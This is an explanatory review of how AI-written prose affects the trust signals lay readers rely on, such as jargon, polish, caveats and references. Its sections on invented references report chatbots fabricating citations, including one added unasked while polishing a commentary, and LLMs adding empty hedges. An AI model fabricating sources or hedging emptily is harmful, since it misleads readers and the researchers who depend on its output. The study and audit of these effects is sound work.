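# Whether AI-written text has weakened the signs readers use to judge technical claims outside their expertise

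## How readers judge technical claims they cannot check

People who read about medicine, climate science or computing outside their own field can rarely test the claims they read. They rely instead on *trust signals*, which are features of a text or its source that a reader takes as evidence that a claim is sound. Examples include clear prose, terms that look right, references and a name the reader recognises. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and write fluent prose on request, now produce many of these signals with almost no effort from the user, whether or not the user understands the subject. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) worry particularly about fluency. They argue that citizens expect it of experts and often take it for technical expertise because they have few other reliable indicators. Experts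 have the same problem when they read outside their field, as when a cardiologist reads about machine learning.

Suppose a researcher announces in a blog post that a new training method cuts an AI model's deceptive answers by 40%. The post is well written, uses the field's terms correctly, cites a dozen papers and ends with a list of limitations. The reader is a lawyer, not a machine-learning researcher. To check the figure, she would need the model before and after the training, the test questions, and the rule for counting an answer as deceptive. She would also need the raw counts, because drops from 10 deceptive answers to 6 and from 1,000 to 600 are both cuts of 40%, but the smaller one could easily be chance.

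In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) describe the usual solution for a layperson who cannot assess what is true, which is to ask whom to believe. Readers then weigh a source's expertise, its integrity (whether it follows the rules of its profession) and its benevolence towards others, according to the literature review *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information*. This question is easier, but telling who is an expert in machine learning also seems to take some knowledge of machine learning. Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from an impostor.

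### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its modern form in *Experts* (2001). A novice faces two apparent experts who contradict each other. She has no opinions in the field, or none she trusts enough to use, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to trust one over the other. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had held that such trust is necessarily blind because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. In the invented example, the problem arises as soon as a second researcher objects that the new method only teaches the model to pass the deception test.

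Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people able to judge expertise (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A reader meets the arguments first, but they are hard for her to use. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if the reader cannot assess its truth with what she knows, and *exoteric* if she can. Much of an expert's case is esoteric. An argument with esoteric premises gives her no *direct* justification, because she cannot see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. It may still give her *indirect* justification. Suppose the post's author rebuts every objection a critic raises, while the critic never manages to answer the author. The reader cannot tell whether any single rebuttal is correct, but she may infer from the pattern that the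 author knows more and is therefore more probably right.

Goldman calls this indicator non-conclusive, and he trusts the manner of delivery much less. Quick, smooth replies might mean that an expert has already thought through the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have the same "stylistic polish" without the expertise. In a footnote, he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the sophists' time and still is in adversarial courts.

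Grundmann, in his own *Experts*, thinks Goldman still concedes too much. A quack can raise and parry objections as well as a competent expert can, and only a reader who was already an expert could tell which objections were good and which answers were correct. His example is a German television debate in January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides do harm at low concentrations. A hospital director, quick-witted and with common sense on his side, faced an epidemiologist who argued awkwardly and cited numbers and countless studies. Both were professors. The hospital director came across as slightly more convincing, although he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared the epidemiologist's view. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time,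 unless the experts are skilled debaters too. "Every time" is probably too strong, since an unrehearsed question can still expose an impostor. But the objection holds against treating polish as a sign of expertise, and it weakens Goldman's more formal test wherever both sides have an answer ready for everything, as they do in public disputes over climate change.

The reader of the blog post is worse off than Goldman's novice in one respect, because nobody in the post argues back. Grundmann treats this as the separate problem of telling whether a single source is an expert at all. With only one text and no exchange, the reader cannot count unanswered objections and can judge the author's performance only by the writing.

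Goldman's other sources of evidence are mostly outside the text. He treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree do so when a trainee has mastered the methods and facts that they accept. On interests, he cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The lawyer can at least ask whether the author's employer sells the model.

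Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five sources, because a claim that only experts can check at one time may later be checkable by anyone. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, when each has many possible wrong answers, is unlikely to be guessing. That record also gives novices some reason to trust the people this expert trains or vouches for. Levy objects more broadly that novices can use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university they trust to a person who works there.

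Ordinary readers seem to use something like Goldman's list without instruction. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare the list with the mechanisms that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier drew from research on how people assess messages, and they find close parallels. People consider a source's past performance and what the majority thinks, and they trust a source more when it seems to have made an effort to provide good information. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo caution that nobody has yet given a systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts, and that Goldman's novices are idealized, always competent and unbiased within the limits of what they know.

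### Signals in a written text

Researchers have no agreed list of trust signals. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) found that many researchers split them into signals from the content, such as emotional appeal, and signals from the context, such as the website's reputation. *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation* (Lucassen, Muilwijk et al., 2013) divides them by what a reader needs in order to use them. Semantic features, such as accuracy and neutrality, require knowledge of the topic. Surface features, such as length, references and images, require only a general sense of what good information looks like. Source features require past experience with the source.

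Readers can see some signals in the text, have to look beyond the text for others, and can test a few against something the author does not control. This difference matters once prose is easy to produce, and neither earlier division quite captures it.

| Where the signal lies | Examples | In the blog post |
|---|---|---|
| In the prose | Clear sentences, correct jargon, the presence of references, exact figures, caveats, length and apparent effort | A lucid explanation, a dozen citations, a list of limitations |
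| In the source | The author's name, record and credentials, employer and funding, place of publication, agreement of other experts | Who the author is, whether the employer sells the model, whether other researchers accept the result |
| In the world | Cited papers that exist and support the claim, sums that add up, code that runs, predictions that come true, independent repetition | Another team uses the method and counts the deceptive answers |

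The same item can belong in different rows depending on how the reader uses it. A reference is part of the prose if she only notices it, but it becomes a check against the world once she looks for the claim in the cited paper.

Lucassen and colleagues asked 40 high-school, undergraduate and doctoral students to think aloud while each judged the credibility of ten Wikipedia articles, half on familiar topics and half on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar topics, the students commented less on the substance and relied more on surface features. One cited "images everywhere" as a reason for trust. Undergraduates and doctoral students trusted articles with higher quality grades more, while high-school students, who used fewer surface features, trusted good and poor articles about equally.

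So surface signals helped readers who knew how to interpret them, at a time when people wrote the articles. But the students were telling finished articles from unfinished ones, which is easier than telling true from false. The grading criteria explicitly mention references, length and images, and the researchers expected even the low-grade articles to be free of major errors. In an earlier experiment by two members of the same team, factual errors in Wikipedia articles lowered trust only to a limited extent among readers who knew the subject, and not among novices.

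### How much a signal is worth

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on a signal's value. Doctors use it for diagnostic tests, where, as Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, explain, it gives how many times more likely a test result is in people with a disease than in people without it. For a trust signal it becomes:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if the claim is sound) ÷ P(signal, if the claim is unsound)

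In a hypothetical set of 200 blog posts, 100 make sound claims and 100 make unsound ones. Careful caveats appear in 80 of the sound posts and 20 of the unsound ones, so they are 4 times as common in sound posts (0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4). If a reader would otherwise give a post even odds of being sound, seeing the caveats multiplies those odds by 4, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If caveats appeared in 80 posts of each kind, the ratio would be 1 and seeing them would not change her odds.

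Goldman uses this ratio to work out what the agreement of other experts adds. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The ratio for their joint belief is the product of two fractions:

- P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)
- P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

The fraction for X measures how much evidence X's opinion provides on its own. If Y believes whatever X believes, the fraction for Y is 1 ÷ 1, and Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement counts only to the extent that Y would have been more likely to disagree had the claim been false, perhaps because Y ran a separate experiment or looked for errors in X's reasoning. Five newsletters that copy the 40% figure from the blog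 post without checking it give the lawyer no more evidence than the blog post alone.

### What "eroded" could mean

Someone who says that AI writing has eroded trust signals may mean that the signals have become less informative, that readers rely on them less, or that they mislead readers more often. The *lens model*, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, has a separate measure for each. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016) defines these measures. *Ecological validity* is the correlation between a cue and the truth, *cue utilisation* is the correlation between the cue and a person's judgement, and *achievement* is the correlation between the judgement and the truth.

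Even trained people can give a cue much more or less weight than it deserves. Yang and Thompson had 97 nurses and nursing students judge, from five vital signs, whether patients in 25 cases drawn from real records were at risk of acute deterioration. The researchers then compared the weight each sign had in those judgements with its weight in a statistical model of what happened to the patients, on a scale where the five weights sum to 1. In the paper version of the cases, temperature had a median weight of 0.149 in the judgements and 0.052 in the model, while level of consciousness had 0.245 in the judgements and 0.301 in the model. Lay readers could similarly keep giving weight to fluent prose after it has stopped being a sign of good work.

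Readers can also make mistakes more often even if a signal stays as informative as before. If the likelihood ratio for caveats stays at 4 but unsound posts become nine times as common as sound ones, as they might if they take almost no effort to write, then 100 of every 1,000 posts are sound. Careful caveats appear in 80 of those and in 180 of the 900 unsound posts. A reader who trusts every post with careful caveats would then be right 31% of the time, down from 80%. A signal can also lose all its information without misleading anyone, if readers have stopped using it and have something better to rely on.

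The three meanings therefore call for different evidence. To find out whether a signal has become less informative, researchers have to compare texts with the quality of the work behind them, which they can do without readers. To measure how much readers rely on a signal, they need readers' judgements, whether or not the claims are true. A study needs both kinds of evidence to show whether readers now misjudge claims more often.

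## Which features of technical prose persuade non-specialists, and which a model can supply

Experiments on technical prose mostly measure how much readers rely on a particular feature as a signal. Researchers write two versions of a text, one with the feature and one without, and compare what readers think of them. The results show what a writer gains by adding the feature. They cannot show whether it is more common in sound work in ordinary writing, because the researchers decide which text gets it. An LLM will add most such features on request.

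### Jargon

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. In the first, 737 people read one-sentence explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as the light some candy gives off when crushed. Every explanation was circular. The plain one for candy amounted to saying that crushing it can produce light. A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, and a third replaced the plain words with technical terms.

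Readers who don't know what a lepton is learn nothing from the jargon about why candy sparks, but they found explanations that used it more satisfying. The plain circular explanations averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding jargon raised the rating by 0.68 points. Replacing plain words with jargon raised it by 0.40, even though readers found the resulting text harder to follow.

Jargon did not make fuller explanations, which set out each step from cause to effect, more satisfying. Adding jargon left satisfaction about the same, substituting it for plain words lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points, and both made the text harder to follow. Complete explanations in plain words averaged 4.4, well above the roughly 3.5 for circular explanations with added jargon. The comparison is rough because different participants rated the two sets, but adding jargon seems to have closed less than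 half the gap in satisfaction between circular and complete explanations.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Participants rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Some participants might have known the terms and learned something from them, so the researchers also tested made-up words, such as "dryholysis" in place of hydrolysis in an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases. Invented jargon also raised satisfaction, including in mock social media posts.

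In one of these experiments, jargon raised readers' estimate of the source's expertise for both complete and circular explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo report this mainly to show that perceived expertise cannot explain the satisfaction ratings, which rose only for circular explanations. But readers rely on this estimate when deciding whom to believe, so jargon helps the author even where it adds nothing to the explanation.

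The effect shrank by about half when participants had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Before they tried, they rated circular explanations with jargon about 1.1 points above those without it. Afterwards the difference was about 0.5, going by the coefficients that Cruz and Lombrozo report. A follow-up question that only a complete explanation could answer had a similar effect. Any reader can try this without expertise, but it exposes only empty explanations, not complete ones that are false.

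Cruz and Lombrozo do not regard their participants as irrational. A reader may take an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for knowledge that other people have, and in several of the experiments jargon made participants more inclined to consult an expert before deciding. This defence is fair as long as someone with that knowledge chose the term. The researchers expect weaker effects among readers who doubt that the jargon is legitimate. The result is also limited because the circular explanations in the first experiment ran to about 20 words at most, there were three to five topics, and participants gave ratings without having to act on them.

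An LLM learns from text full of technical terms and can use them in any field. Cruz and Lombrozo conjecture that models may even add jargon by default, because people like explanations that contain it and developers build models to give engaging answers. That would be odd, since their experiments also suggest that jargon makes a good explanation worse.

### Easy reading and scientific style

*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether lay readers trust text more when it is easier to follow, as the advice to write simply assumes. Each of the 1,467 participants read four short research summaries, and the researchers separately varied how easy the text was and how scientific its style was. A more scientific style raised trust in both the author and the text. Ease had no effect on trust, whether the style was scientific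 or not.

Scientific style had less influence on readers who rely on their own judgement to decide what is true, and more on those who want definite answers and those who believe that claims should agree across several sources. The last finding is awkward because most guides to careful reading recommend comparing sources. Perhaps this last group takes a scientific style as a sign that the writer has already made the comparison, but the experiment did not test this.

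An early experiment with an LLM seems to suggest the opposite. In *From complexity to clarity* (2024), described in SciComm Bites' *Can AI Make Science More Trustworthy?*, David Markowitz compared the abstracts and human-written lay summaries of papers from the journal PNAS with summaries by GPT-4. The GPT-4 summaries had shorter sentences and more common words. People who read them, without knowing who or what had written them, rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, though slightly less intelligent, and did better on a quiz about the research.

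Part of the conflict comes from what each experiment changed. Jonas and colleagues varied how easy the text was to read while controlling for scientific style. GPT-4 wrote a new summary, which could differ from the human one in content and order as well as ease. The experiments also started from different texts. Human-written summaries in PNAS often remain heavy with jargon, whereas Jonas and colleagues used a type of text meant for lay readers from the outset. Simplifying a hard text may increase trust more than simplifying one that is already readable.

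The lower intelligence ratings suggest another explanation. A plain text may make its author look both more open and less expert, so its effect on trust would depend on whether a question makes readers think of openness or expertise. Cruz and Lombrozo's later experiments fit this reading. In a complete explanation, replacing plain words with jargon made the text less satisfying, but adding jargon still made the source look more expert.

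GPT-4 is now an old model, and results about LLMs go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth of the original effect or less remained. Markowitz's main result is more likely to still hold than most, because it concerns how people respond to simpler text, which has probably changed little since 2024.

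Models can supply either style. The model-written summaries in Markowitz's study were simpler than the human ones, but researchers who ask a model to polish their prose tend to get something more formal. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared over 37,000 papers on language processing from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Authors increasingly wrote "utilize" instead of "use", "comprehensive" instead of "good" and "subsequently" instead of "then".

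Academic prose also changes for reasons unrelated to LLMs, so Miletić and Falk ran a controlled test. They collected ten prompts that colleagues and students said they used to improve their writing, such as a request to polish a text, and had GPT-3.5 apply them to 3,000 passages from papers that predated ChatGPT. The rewritten passages had longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. Several of the words that had become more common in real papers also appeared in the rewrites. This makes LLMs a likely cause of much of the change, although the test used one old model and authors can pick up stylistic habits from texts they read.

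Biomedical writing shows the same thing on a larger scale. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that suddenly became far more frequent than expected from earlier years. They concluded from the excess of style words that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts of 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers. The figure is a lower bound because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

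Polished prose can impress even readers who know the subject. In a small pilot study, Miletić and Falk asked 20 experts in the field to rate pairs of passages, one original and one rewritten, for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Overall, the experts found the rewritten passages clearer and more exciting, although they expressed negative views of LLMs in their comments. It is still unclear how much formal words, such as "utilize" instead of "use", affect lay readers. Jonas and colleagues did not test such words by themselves, and formal vocabulary may be only a small part of what makes a style look scientific.

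### Caveats

Caveats could make a claim more or less persuasive to a lay reader, since they may look like candour or like a sign of weak evidence. Cruz and Lombrozo did not vary them. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to measure how LLMs hedge by comparing 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four LLMs: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human texts all appeared before ChatGPT, in outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker* for the experts and Medium for the non-experts.

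Bakhshi divides hedges into *genuine* and *performed* markers. A genuine marker ties a claim to evidence or states how likely the claim is, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." A performed marker sounds cautious but gives no source of uncertainty, such as saying that a relationship "is deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" or that something depends on how one defines causation, without giving a definition. An LLM marked which kinds appeared in each sentence of every text. The count divided by the number of sentences is the text's density.

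| Average per text | Human experts | Human non-experts | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed markers per 100 sentences | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Genuine markers per 100 sentences | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Genuine markers for each performed one (calculated from the rows above) | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Bakhshi's genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |

LLM texts contained twice as many performed markers as expert or non-expert texts, which hardly differed from each other. LLM texts also more often ended by declaring uncertainty, such as by calling a matter "an open question" (24%, compared with 8% of non-expert texts and 2.7% of expert texts).

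The last two rows of the table disagree about who comes out worst, and the reason is a flaw in the formula. Bakhshi defines the ratio as

ratio = genuine density ÷ (performed density + 1)

and adds the 1, as in a companion formula, to avoid dividing by zero. But the densities are per sentence, so the performed density is only 0.06 to 0.11, and the 1 swamps it. The result is little more than the genuine density over again. Bakhshi reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that genuine markers outweigh performed ones, yet a text would need more than one genuine marker in every sentence to reach it. Plain division shows that genuine markers outnumber performed ones in all three groups, with LLMs last.

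Bakhshi's main score has the same weakness. *Form-meaning divergence* is meant to show how far a text's rhetoric outruns its evidence:

divergence = rhetorical device density × performed density ÷ (genuine density + 1)

The score averaged 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for LLMs. If a writer went from the non-experts' rate of genuine hedging to the experts', the denominator would rise from 1.18 to 1.28 and the score would fall by only 8%. So the score mostly reflects rhetorical devices and performed hedges, and genuine hedges barely affect it. The simple count of performed markers is a sounder finding than the score.

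Even that count depends on doubtful assumptions. Bakhshi sorts hedges by their wording, which is a poor guide to whether a hedge is deserved. "It depends on how one defines causation" may be exactly right if the next paragraph gives the definitions, while an author can add "may" or "probably" to any sentence with no evidence in mind. Testing calibration would require claims whose truth somebody knows, to see whether the hedges fall on the shaky ones. Human coders also did not systematically check the LLM's marking.

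The instructions to the models are a more serious problem. Each prompt told the model to take a position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced performed hesitancy, and that ordinary LLM output would show more of it. It is at least as plausible that the prompts increased it, because a writer who has to discuss uncertainty in an essay on the philosophy of mind, with no data to be uncertain about, will use phrases about complexity. Nobody gave the human authors such an instruction, and many of them probably had editors who cut such phrases.

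The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that when someone asks for caveats, LLMs supply both kinds, and more of the empty kind than published human essayists do. It cannot help a reader judge a particular text, because the LLM texts varied a great deal (the standard deviation of the performed density was 0.102, nearly as large as the average). The texts were also essays on subjects such as ethics, psychology and technology policy, while the lawyer in the earlier example is reading a report of an experiment. Such a report can include specific caveats, such as "We tested one model on 200 questions," which give her something to ask about, unlike "further research is needed."

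### References that do not exist

A reader who only notices that a text has references cannot tell real ones from invented ones. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, interviewed Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University who led a large count of invented references. According to Topaz, they have the right format, a plausible date, a title that suits the paper and the names of real, well-known researchers. Topaz started counting after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary that Topaz had asked it to polish. Topaz checked every reference but missed the invented one, which a journal editor caught.

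Early chatbots often invented references. *AI-assisted peer review* recounts that Walters and Wilder examined 636 citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some other models still do.

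Published papers have so far gone in the opposite direction. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The team searched for each title in two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1%. An LLM then removed entries that were not academic references, such as web pages, and corrected titles that the software had misread. A second search left 1.54% unmatched, which the team looked for on Google Scholar.

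A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, because it may be badly garbled or cite an obscure work. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not call any single reference invented. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If those trends held to the end of the year, the four archives received about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

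Topaz's team used a stricter method in *The Lancet* and got far smaller numbers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two audits. The team checked 97.1 million references that had a DOI or a PubMed ID, the standard identifiers for papers, and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 biomedical papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

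These two audits both cover PubMed Central, but their estimates differ more than twentyfold, a larger gap than first appears. The articles in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% comes to roughly 14 invented references per 100 papers in August 2025. Topaz reports a later but lower rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or about 0.6 per 100.

The methods err in opposite directions. The Lancet team's check probably missed invented references that had no identifier, though the team worked to separate fabrication from slips and shortened titles, reaching 91% accuracy by Topaz's account. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured includes any reference that became harder to match after 2022, for whatever reason. Their method also misses some inventions, because it tests only whether the title exists. The true rate in biomedical journals probably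 lies between the two estimates. Both audits found a steep rise, which is better established than the rate itself.

Smaller counts, in which people examined individual references, also show an increase in invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and kept only those that could be proved to be invented, which left 30 in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, a leading conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had the title and venue of a real paper but listed entirely wrong authors, so Zhao and colleagues' title search would have accepted it.

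Researchers who work on AI do no better. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, after three to five expert reviewers had read each one. The data came from GPTZero, which sells AI detection and so has an interest in finding cases, but its staff checked each reference by hand and published the full list.

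Automated checking can also create a false rise in fabricated references. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested LLMs as reference checkers and found that most of them wrongly flagged far more real papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023, probably because the recent papers appeared too late to be in the models' training data. Two models with later training data did not show the problem. A chatbot may make the same mistake when someone asks it whether a recent reference exists without letting it search. This problem does not undermine the counts above, which relied on databases or people to confirm which references were missing.

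Invented references multiplied while models improved, partly because of publication delays. Topaz puts the time from submission to publication in biomedicine at 100 to 200 days, and uses this to explain why the number of invented references began to climb only in mid-2024, well after ChatGPT appeared. Delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues saw the steepest rise begin at the same time on preprint servers, where papers appear within days. They suggest that authors had moved from using LLMs to polish sentences to using them to find sources. Authors may also be using older or cheaper models than the ones Queen and Zou praise, and the number should fall if the better models spread.

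Topaz says that the Lancet count establishes the problem but not its cause, and mentions companies that sell ready-made papers as another possible source. Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence about the cause. In their arXiv data, fields and individual papers with more signs of LLM writing also had more invented references. The correlation across fields was moderate (0.44).

### What a reference list still tells a reader

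An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the reference list, but weaker evidence that the claim is wrong or even that the author didn't read real sources. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that PNAS retracted in July 2026. The researchers had the PubMed IDs of their sources and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references Copilot produced do not exist. The researchers may well have read real papers and lost the correct references at this last step, which must have seemed clerical.

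In another case from the same article, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used generative AI "to find and understand" sources. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. A reader could not have told the two situations apart by reading the text alone.

Most papers with invented references have only a few. Zhao and colleagues found many papers with one or two among mostly real ones, although they had expected that a small number of careless authors might account for most of the invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1. A reader who looks up three references at random in a paper with only one or two invented ones will usually find all three.

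A reference list with no invented entries is very weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that one biomedical paper in ten is unsound, and that every paper with an invented reference is among them. At the Lancet team's rate of one paper in 277, 96.4% of the unsound papers would still have clean lists. The likelihood ratio for a clean list is then 1 ÷ 0.964, or 1.04. If five times as many papers had invented references, it would be about 1.2. Better models will push the ratio closer to 1, because they will produce clean lists for authors who have read none of the papers listed.

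References to real works can also be flawed. Among the citations to real works in Walters and Wilder's test, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the references that LLMs suggest for passages in papers with the ones the human authors chose. The models tended to suggest older work. The age gap was widest where the author cited research to contrast with it. It was 0.4 to 0.8 years larger there than for other citations, depending on the model, even among works old enough for every model to know. The difference is small, but older references do outsiders the most harm here, because outsiders would want to know about the latest disagreement.

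Journals have not been effective at filtering out invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived. When Topaz's team counted, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. The problem also affects reports that businesspeople read. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, covers the discovery that one of the consulting firm's publications about AI was full of AI hallucinations.

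### Signals that were already weak

Several of these signals misled readers before chatbots could produce them. Cruz and Lombrozo wrote their jargon-filled explanations to mislead in a controlled way, building on earlier research in which a made-up word for a phenomenon was enough to make an explanation more attractive. Goldman's well-coached witnesses and the faulty Wikipedia articles that novices kept trusting also predate LLMs.

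Even so, jargon may have helped readers judge ordinary writing. Anyone can borrow one technical term, but someone without training would once have had trouble using fifty of them correctly over several pages. The experiments used texts of a few sentences, so they provide little evidence about this harder task. LLMs have now made that task easy too.

The existence of references is a different case because readers could once rely on it. Topaz describes the typical errors of earlier years as wrong page numbers and misreported findings in citations of real papers. Even then, a real reference showed only that the author had come across the paper, so a lay reader was wrong to take a dozen of them as proof that the research supported the claim.

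## How cheap writing changes what good writing reveals

Correct jargon throughout a long text used to be what economists call a *costly signal*. Such a signal stays reliable because people who lack the quality it indicates find it harder to produce. High cost alone doesn't make a signal reliable. Printing a report on expensive paper costs an expert and an impostor the same, so readers can't tell from the paper which of them wrote it.

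In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin give the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe has no use for the lion. The test works because killing one is far easier for the strong than for the weak, and it stops working when everybody has a gun.

### The cost gap

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence made the argument about education, using a numerical example. Workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Workers can acquire education, which does not make them more productive in this example. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

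Someone in Group I who reaches y* ends up with 2 − y*, compared with 1 for getting no education, so Group I gets none if y* is above 1. Someone in Group II who reaches y* ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is correct. Spence's "critical assumption" is that signalling costs fall as ability rises. Without it, everyone makes the same choice, so the employer can't use education to tell the groups apart.

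Here, careful technical prose takes the place of education, and the two groups are authors who don't understand their subject and authors who do. If an LLM cuts the first group's effort from y to y/2, the same as the second group's, any bar worth reaching for one group is worth reaching for the other, so no bar separates them. If an LLM instead made writing ten times easier for both groups, their efforts would be y/10 and y/20, and any bar between 10 and 20 would still separate them. Easier writing therefore weakens the signal by closing the gap between the groups, or by requiring a bar so high that no text can reach it.

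Spence also points out that a signal can indicate one ability but not another, because only one of them may make the signal easier to produce. Clear prose was presumably always a better sign of writing ability than of a properly run experiment.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) fitted a signalling model to data from Freelancer.com and simulated a job market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before LLMs, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Real applications may still reveal something about ability, so these figures describe an extreme case. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied a large platform where an AI writing tool became available. Afterwards, the correlation between how well a cover letter fitted the job and whether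 the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead.

### Whether the bar can rise

If weak authors can now write well, strong authors might have to write even better to stand out. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early-career workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. There is always an equilibrium in which workers' submissions still reveal their ability to the market. Less able workers buy output, so more able workers have to submit more to stand apart. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than they did before it existed.

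Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. Over some range of quality, a weak applicant with AI can improve a cover letter with less effort than a strong applicant writing by hand, so a slightly better letter no longer identifies the strong applicant. A much better letter would, but it may take more effort than the recognition is worth. Both applicants then send equally good letters, and the employer cannot tell them apart unless they can offer something AI is less able to supply, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari also finds that AI companies can profit from improving their tools for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then have to buy more assistance to stand out.

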